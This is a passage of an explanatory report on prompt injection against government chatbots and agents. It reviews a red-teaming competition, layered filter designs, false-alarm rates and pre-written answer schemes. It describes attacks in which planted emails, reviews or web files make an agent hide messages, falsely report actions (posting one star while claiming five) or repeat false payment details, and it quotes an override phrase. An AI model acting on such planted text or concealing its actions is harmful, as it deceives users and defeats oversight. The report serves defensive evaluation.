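An official still reviews each file, but the protection this gives depends on how carefully they read it. Cisneros-González and colleagues cite research on officials who trust automated advice too readily, but also public-sector experiments that found less deference than one might expect. Their own study can't settle the question because no officials took part. An official with many files to clear in little time is more likely to rely on the summary.

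### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which participants could make repeated attempts. The security company Gray Swan organised it with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. The 50 most active participants accounted for around 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect the skill of a few dozen people.

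Each of the 41 scenarios gave an AI agent an ordinary job and let the participant write one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a product review. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing the attack. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and the planted text makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An appraiser who asked for a list of new appeals could miss one in the same way.

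Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants found a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

The headline rates exclude successful attacks that the model did not hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and hid it in roughly half of those cases. The 16% figure is the relevant one for an office where software passes the result straight to a database, because nobody reads the reply.

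Of the three types of agent, those that use tools such as email and records most resemble a document reader, since the planted text reaches them in a field of a message or a review. Attacks on these agents succeeded 4.82% of the time, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a screen and 2.51% for those that write code. The competition had no separate category for summarising submitted files. Its success criteria mostly required an action, so a false figure in a summary, the hardest problem in the Spanish study, would usually not have counted as a successful attack.

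The conditions favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation, knew exactly what action to cause, and could keep trying with immediate feedback. The organisers also had the companies' own filters switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind. By contrast, someone appealing a valuation submits one letter and may never learn how the assistant summarised it.

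An attacker can practise on other models before targeting the office's chatbot. The organisers replayed successful attacks against other models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of attempts against each of the others, while the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the office uses would do best to practise on the strongest one he can get. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

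Suppose an office processes 20,000 applications a year and one in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, which is probably a high guess at present. If 8.5% of those instructions worked, the office would expect nearly two successful attacks a year, compared with one every ten years at 0.5%. The choice of model makes that much difference, and a general reputation for ability is a poor guide, because the organisers found only a weak link, which could be chance, between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance. Special training does not guarantee resistance either. Meta trained SecAlign to resist injection, yet the organisers' sample of successful attacks contains 217 against it and 44 against Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign faced fewer scenarios.

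In the replay, 16% of the collected attacks worked against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that the organisers added after the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An office that buys finished software should ask the supplier which model it runs and whether the supplier can change it without telling anyone. TrueRoll's press release does not name a model.

### Residents and false payment details

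The victim can also be a resident who asks an honest question. If her assistant can act for her, planted text can make it act against her. In one competition scenario, a shopper asks an agent to post a five-star review, and the agent posts one star but tells her it posted five. An assistant that files exemption forms could similarly report a filing it never made, and the resident would find out when her tax bill arrived without the exemption.

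An assistant that only answers questions can still direct a taxpayer's money to a thief. Someone could get a short, false notice into the documents that a county's chatbot searches, stating that the tax office has changed its payment page or telephone number. To be retrieved, the notice only has to closely match a question such as "How do I pay my property tax?" It doesn't need to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

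Paying a year's tax bill to a thief could cost an owner much more than bad advice about an appeal. The owner would lose the whole payment and probably still owe the county. The thief also knows when to act, because everyone's bill tends to fall due around the same date.

Parts of this scheme are already routine. Spammers upload advertising files to official websites through forms that store attachments at public addresses, because search engines rank those sites highly. Fraudsters plant false customer-service numbers where people searching for a company will find them. Both practices are older than chatbots, but an assistant that copies a whole website or searches the live web will read the same material.

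Laboratory tests suggest that a model would often repeat a false payment notice. In the Spanish study, an undefended assistant passed on false payment or contact details in 26 of 100 attempts. With all three defences it never did, though the true rate could still be up to about 4%. That assistant was writing for an official, and its prompt contained no correct payment details for residents. A county chatbot would usually find the real payment page alongside the false notice, and might give either or both. The customer reviews that reached shop chatbots show that text from strangers gets into working systems. To reach taxpayers, a false payment address would have to get into a county chatbot's sources, be found by the chatbot and be repeated in its answer. This is plausible, but none of these tests showed the whole sequence.

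False contact and payment details are simple to check for, because a tax office has only a few telephone numbers and perhaps one payment page. Ordinary software can compare every number, link and account in a reply with a list the office maintains, and remove anything that isn't on it. This works whether the false detail came from a thief, an outdated page or a model error. A better version has the software add the payment details itself, so that the model never writes them. A number spelled out in words could get past the list check, but it would matter less if the correct number appeared beneath every answer.

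### The right to publish

Limiting an assistant to official pages may not keep out strangers' text, because the software checks a page's address and can't tell who wrote it. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses failed for this reason when the registration of one lapsed. A county could make the same mistake if it moves to a new web address and lets the old one expire while its assistant still accepts pages from the old site.

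The more common weakness is that many people can put text on a county's site without breaking in. Several departments have publishing accounts, and the contractor who redesigned the site may have one too. Clubs add events to the calendar. The minutes of a public hearing may include letters from residents, and appeal evidence may be stored next to the forms. An attacker would need a publisher's account to plant text on GOV.UK, but an upload form may be enough on a small county's site.

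Visitors would probably never see such a file because no page links to it. Software that copies the site may find it anyway, and the assistant would then treat it the same as official guidance. Source links help residents catch ordinary errors, but here they would make things worse because they would lead to a document on the county's own site. The assistant may also keep its copy after staff delete the file, until the software next reads the site, so staff need a way to remove a document from the store directly.

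An office can reduce the risk by letting the assistant read only a list of approved pages instead of the whole site. The list should include the payment page, the exemption rules and the calendar of due dates, and leave out comments, meeting minutes and uploaded files. One named person should approve additions. Maintaining the list takes some work, and residents will sometimes ask about something that isn't on it, as they did in Hall County. When a resident asks where to send money, it is safer for the assistant to say it doesn't know than to answer from an unapproved page.

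Staff can use a harmless test to find out how open their assistant is to planted text. They submit a file with an invented office and opening time through each public form on the site. After the software next copies the site, they ask the assistant when that office opens.

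## Attack filters for public-service chatbots: detection and false alarms

The filter in the Spanish study read application files, where an order to archive the case looks out of place. A filter on a public chatbot has to check every question residents type, and nearly all of those are legitimate. It can miss an attack or block a legitimate question, and Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that evaluations seldom measure the second error.

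### CivicShield's simulation

CivicShield, which Patil published in March 2026, is a seven-layer defence design for government chatbots. The outermost layer is signed system prompts and permission checks of the kind the booking assistant lacked. The next layers search for known attack phrases, analyse the meaning of each message, keep a running risk score for the conversation, and flag statistically unusual conversations. For risky questions, the system compares answers from several models, and staff take over the hardest cases.

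Patil, the sole author, simulated only the four middle layers and reports no live deployment. In the simulation, these layers flagged 72.9% of the 716 attack scenarios and 13.8% of the 720 harmless ones.

The meaning check contributed most to detection. It measures how close a message is in meaning to a set of 15 sentences about hacking, data theft and similar subjects, and to a set of 15 about government services. Of all the attacks, 43.6% were caught only by this check, compared with 1.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% for the other three layers. The meaning check depends heavily on vocabulary. In one public test set, it flagged all ten requests about malware but only two of ten about harassment.

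In 566 of the 716 simulated attacks, someone simply asks for harmful content, such as a sexist email, which is not the kind of attack a tax office needs to worry about. The other 150 try to manipulate the chatbot, and the layers flagged about 95% of them. The risk score caught all 70 attacks that build up slowly over 10 to 25 messages, while the meaning check caught 54. But Patil wrote these 150 himself, and his own scenarios seem to have been easier to catch. He could compare his scenarios with public ones for two types of harmful request. The layers flagged 77% of his and 71% of the public ones for one type, and 70% of his and 47% of the public ones for the other.

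To reduce false alarms, CivicShield blocks a message flagged by the meaning check only if there is a second warning sign, such as another flag in the same conversation. Otherwise the message goes to the model with extra monitoring. This lowered the false alarm rate from 13.8% (flagged) to 2.9% (blocked), but it also let most of the flagged attacks through, so 72.9% of attacks were flagged and only 29.3% were blocked. Patil expects the last two layers to deal with the attacks that got through, but he did not simulate those layers. His comparison with other systems puts the 72.9% next to the 2.9%, although the first counts flags and the second counts blocks.

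The 2.9% average comes from 21 blocked scenarios, all among the 150 simulated conversations about government services. The layers therefore blocked 14% of the only harmless scenarios that resembled a resident using a public service over several messages. The other 570 scenarios were single questions, which could hardly produce a second flag. Patil concludes from those single questions that legitimate queries are "never blocked".

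Most of the 21 blocked conversations came from the layer that looks for unusual conversations. It takes six measurements of each conversation and flags any conversation more than two standard deviations above average on at least one. If the measurements were independent and followed a bell curve, about 13% of ordinary conversations would be flagged by chance. The layer flagged 16 of the 150, or 10.7%, and caught only one attack that the other layers missed. On these figures, an office would do better without it. Under the blocking rule Patil describes, at most five of the 21 conversations should have been blocked, so either the rule or the results table is wrong.

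### When layers multiply protection

Patil's main argument for having many layers is that an attack must get past all of them. He estimates that a slowly escalating attack has a 30% chance of passing the meaning check, 15% for the risk score, 20% for the unusual-conversation check and 5% for the human reviewers. If the layers fail independently, the chance of passing all four is

0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045,

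or about one in 2,200. These are estimates based on published work on other systems.

He acknowledges that layers may miss the same attacks, and says 8.2% would get through if failures were highly correlated. But by his own estimates the rate can't exceed 5%, because an attack must pass every layer and the strictest one lets through 5%.

The 5% is also too generous because it assumes that reviewers see the attack, but an attack that none of the three automatic layers flags never reaches them. Without the reviewers, an attack's chance of success is 0.9% if the three layers fail independently. If they tend to miss the same attacks, it could be as high as 15%.

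Whether the layers fail differently depends more on what information each one receives than on which field it borrows from. Patil argues that his layers fail differently because they borrow from fields including network security, immunology and aviation. In the simulation, however, the meaning check, the risk score and the unusual-conversation check all rely on scores from the same small language model, so a message that this model places far from the hacking sentences will look fairly innocent on all three. On the largest public set of harmful requests, the meaning check alone flagged 70.9% and the four layers together flagged 71.2%, so the other three layers added almost nothing.

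Ahmed and colleagues, whose framework dates from June 2026, built a customer-support chatbot and attacked it under every combination of three defences. One checks the question, another labels each part of the context by its source and scans the retrieved passages, and the third checks the answer. The table compares the share of attacks that succeeded with the share expected if the defences failed independently. The question check alone, for example, let through 62% of the attacks that worked on the undefended chatbot (44.2 out of 71.4).

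| Defences in use | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Expected if failures were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | |
| Question check | 44.2 | |
| Source labels | 51.8 | |
| Answer check | 38.6 | |
| Question check and labels | 31.5 | 32.1 |
| Question and answer checks | 26.7 | 23.9 |
| Labels and answer check | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| All three | 11.3 | 17.3 |

On these figures, multiplying is a fair approximation, and the full set did better than multiplying predicts. The one pair that did worse combines the question and answer checks, which share a model for judging meaning. This fits Patil's warning about correlated failures, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The paper also claims that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but in its own results the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is 60.1.

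The test was small, with 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions. Each attack was a single message from an attacker who did not know the defences. The false alarm rate was 4.8% with all three defences but 7.4% with only the labels and the answer check. This is puzzling, because adding a defence shouldn't let through a legitimate question that the other two would have stopped. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that fewer attacks reach the answer check, but false alarms come from harmless questions, which contain no attacks. The difference is only about six questions, and an office should probably plan for the higher figure.

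People who keep trying can still get through several layers of protection. SecurityWeek's *Beware* describes a 2023 public challenge in which over 34,500 people tried to get a secret out of a GPT-3.5 chatbot run by the security company Immersive Labs. At one of the lower levels of protection 88% succeeded, and at the hardest of the ten 17% still did. The model is long out of date, but more recent research has similar findings. Patil cites a study in which attackers who adapted to each defence beat 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although most of these had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

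### Five versions of a tourism chatbot

Shih and Kang (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism*, tested a chatbot that a technology company built for visitors to Hsinchu, Taiwan. Like a tax assistant, it covers one subject for one place. They sent 674 adversarial prompts to each of five versions of the chatbot.

| Version | Prompts blocked, of 674 |
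|---|---|
| No defence | 5 |
| Instruction to discuss only tourism and keep the system prompt secret | 213 |
| The same, with a gatekeeper in front | 301 |
| The same, answering only from retrieved passages | 301 |
| GPT-5 with few added defences | 249 |

The first four versions ran on GPT-4o. A plain instruction raised the number of blocked prompts from 5 to 213, a much larger effect than in the water-bottle shop experiment, where most models already refused open off-topic requests. But the chatbot blocked 5 of the 19 attempts to extract its instructions whether or not it was told to keep the system prompt secret.

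The gatekeeper stopped all 19. It uses a model call to sort questions into those about tourism, those about the chatbot itself, and everything else. It also looks for typical attack phrases and coded text, and compares the question with the documents in the store. If a tourism question matches no document well, the chatbot asks the visitor to clarify instead of refusing, which is a good way to treat honest people who word things strangely.

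The paper gives two block rates for its best version, 100% and 45%, and both describe the same 301 blocked prompts. The 100% rate covers a "focused subset" of 301 attacks, which is also the number that the researchers could assign to an attack type. The 45% rate includes the other 373 prompts, all of which got through. Some of those may not have been attacks, in which case the true rate lies between the two figures.

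The attack tests included no ordinary questions, so they don't measure false alarms. Shih and Kang also report over 95% accuracy on 223 ordinary questions, both with and without the defences, but don't say how many of the failures were refusals.

### 26,000 questions and very few attacks

The two pilots of GOV.UK Chat drew more than 26,000 questions, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The service has its own guardrails, but its question count helps show what CivicShield's rates would mean in practice. If every question were legitimate, CivicShield's layers would flag about 3,590 and block about 750. An office that blocked everything flagged would turn away all 3,590. At the rates Ahmed and colleagues measured, between about 1,250 and 1,900 questions would be stopped or altered.

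These estimates may be too high. Of the 720 harmless scenarios, 450 came from a collection of safe questions written to resemble harmful ones, and Patil put security-related messages into 40% of his simulated conversations. Most questions about due dates look nothing like these. The rates also apply to whole scenarios, some of which are conversations of up to ten messages, so they are only a rough guide to single questions.

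Now suppose that one question in 1,000 is an attack, which makes 26 attacks among 25,974 honest questions.

| | Flag doubtful messages | Block only with a second warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 26 | 19 | 8 |
| Honest questions caught | 3,584 | 753 |
| Share of alerts that are attacks | 0.5% | 1% |

A reviewer would read about 190 flagged messages for each real attack. At two minutes a message, the review would take 120 hours, and staff would read thousands of residents' private questions to find 19 attacks. After a few days, most reviewers would start clicking through the messages without reading them.

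The problem arises because attacks are rare, so a better detector helps less than one might expect. A filter that caught all 26 attacks and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest questions would still raise about 260 false alarms, and only one alert in 11 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real at CivicShield's detection rate, the filter could flag only about one honest question in 1,400. Shire and Kim do a similar calculation for two detectors, with 999 legitimate inputs for each attack, and find that about 7% and 4% of the alerts would be real. This is why *PromptShield* (2025) puts a low false positive rate ahead of catching every attack.

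Attacks may be more common than one in 1,000. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts in its pilots, about 2% of the questions. At that rate, about nine in ten flags would still be false alarms. A newly launched government chatbot probably attracts more people trying to break it than a county tax assistant in its third year.

An office also has to choose its threshold before it knows what residents will ask. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for AI agents, acknowledges that it set its 1% threshold on the same harmless data it tested on, which favours the detectors. A supplier's figure may have the same flaw, so an office should ask which questions the supplier used to set the threshold.

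Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on what an attack can do. If one question in 1,000 is an attack, the stricter setting turns away about 100 residents for each attack it stops. That is too many for a chatbot like Marty, where the worst result so far is a little Python code. If the assistant can open records, a successful attack could easily do more harm than 100 refusals, but a permission check in the software stops theft of records without refusing anyone's question.

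### Whether a narrow subject makes filtering easier

One reasonable argument for narrow assistants is that attacks on them may be easier to detect. Residents ask a tax office about the same few things, so a filter could learn what a normal question looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. Questions to a general assistant follow no such pattern.

*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for single-purpose assistants. The method gives the model about 30 pairs of questions, each with one on-topic and one off-topic, and records the model's internal activity as it reads them. It uses the average difference between the two groups to measure how strongly a new question conflicts with the assistant's restrictions. This signal weakens during an attack but doesn't vanish. In one example, an attacker told a recipe assistant that its restrictions no longer applied.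 The assistant answered a question about recycling, but noted in the same reply that recycling was outside its original scope.

With the threshold set to allow at most 1% false positives, the detector missed fewer than 1% of attacks. That is far better than CivicShield, but the test was easier. Wang and colleagues used harmless questions generated by a model and kept only those the assistant had already accepted. This left out any question strange enough for the assistant to refuse, and those are the most likely to cause false alarms. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models over the internet don't normally provide.

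A chatbot's narrow subject also makes only off-topic attacks easier to detect. Wang and colleagues define an attack as a request that breaks the assistant's restrictions, and their examples are mostly off-topic. An attempt to redirect a bill reminder would look much like a normal tax question. Even off-topic attacks can use on-topic vocabulary. In the Hsinchu tests, attackers put harmless tourist trivia in front of a coded instruction, and the gatekeeper let the message through because it resembled the stored documents.

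Legitimate questions also vary more than the argument assumes, although the simple ones do resemble each other. A resident who writes "ignore my previous question, I meant the 2024 bill" is opening with one of the best-known attack phrases. Another may say that he could kill whoever valued his house, or that somebody has hacked his account and changed the address. A woman hiding from her former husband might ask how people find out who owns a house, and he might ask the same question. Some residents will describe a death, a divorce and a job loss before asking about the due date.

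Patil notes that cleaning up text to catch disguised attacks can damage Chinese, Arabic and Hindi script, and that people with cognitive disabilities or limited English may converse in ways that a statistical check would flag as abnormal. He sets a target of less than 1% false refusals for people with accessibility needs but did not measure the actual rate. The Hsinchu chatbot handles Mandarin, English and Japanese but not dialects or slang, and the tests in *PIDS-Bench* are in English only. So there is little evidence on how any of these filters would treat the 70 or more languages that Cuyahoga County's assistant offers.

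Training a filter on awkward but harmless questions written by staff can make an office think it has fixed false alarms when it hasn't. In Shire and Kim's tests, one detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, yet it wrongly flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Training on specially written harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Those prompts are a stress test, so ordinary residents would trigger fewer false alarms.

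They did not test whether training on examples from the same source would close the gap. A narrow assistant could have an advantage here, since a tax office that has run a chatbot for a year has thousands of real questions on its one subject. The office would need to remove personal details first. It would also need to include the questions that the old filter refused, or the new filter would learn to refuse the same people.

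### Choosing among pre-written answers

An office can avoid much of this by not letting the model write the answers. Staff write a numbered list of answers, and the model reads the resident's question and returns only the number of the one that fits best. Ordinary software then displays that answer. This is a version of the action-selector pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider immune to prompt injection.

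If a chatbot can only choose from a list of official answers, no text from the model reaches the screen. An attacker who takes over the model therefore can't get it to write code, reveal the system prompt or agree that he owes nothing. At worst, he can show himself the wrong official answer. Planted documents have no effect either, because the chatbot retrieves nothing. The model also can't invent a rule, so an office that had checked its list would not have told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, as New York's chatbot did.

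Having the model choose from prewritten answers also makes an input filter largely unnecessary, which avoids the filter's false alarms. A resident who writes "ignore my previous question" and asks about the 2024 bill gets the answer. The model can still choose the wrong answer, probably more often for people who word their questions unusually. Displaying the question that each answer was written for would help them notice the mistake.

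A chatbot limited to a list of standard answers can't handle questions that need more than a standard paragraph, such as whether a particular homeowner has missed her deadline. The Dallas appeal chatbot seems to have helped people most by discussing which comparable houses supported their case, which a list of answers can't do. If the list is short, the chatbot will tell many residents to call the office, although it was supposed to reduce those calls.

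A long list of answers is expensive to maintain. Two hundred answers in 70 languages make 14,000 texts, and if a due date that appears in ten answers changes, 700 texts need correcting. The office could store each date once and have software insert it. It would still have to pay for translation or rely on a machine, though staff could check machine translations of fixed answers before publishing them.

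An office can use pre-written answers for payment details, due dates and anything else where a mistake costs money and the right answer is the same for everyone, and let the model write the rest. It can also use them to answer messages that a filter has flagged, instead of refusing those messages. An attacker then gets an official paragraph about property tax, and a resident flagged by mistake gets one that may well answer her question.
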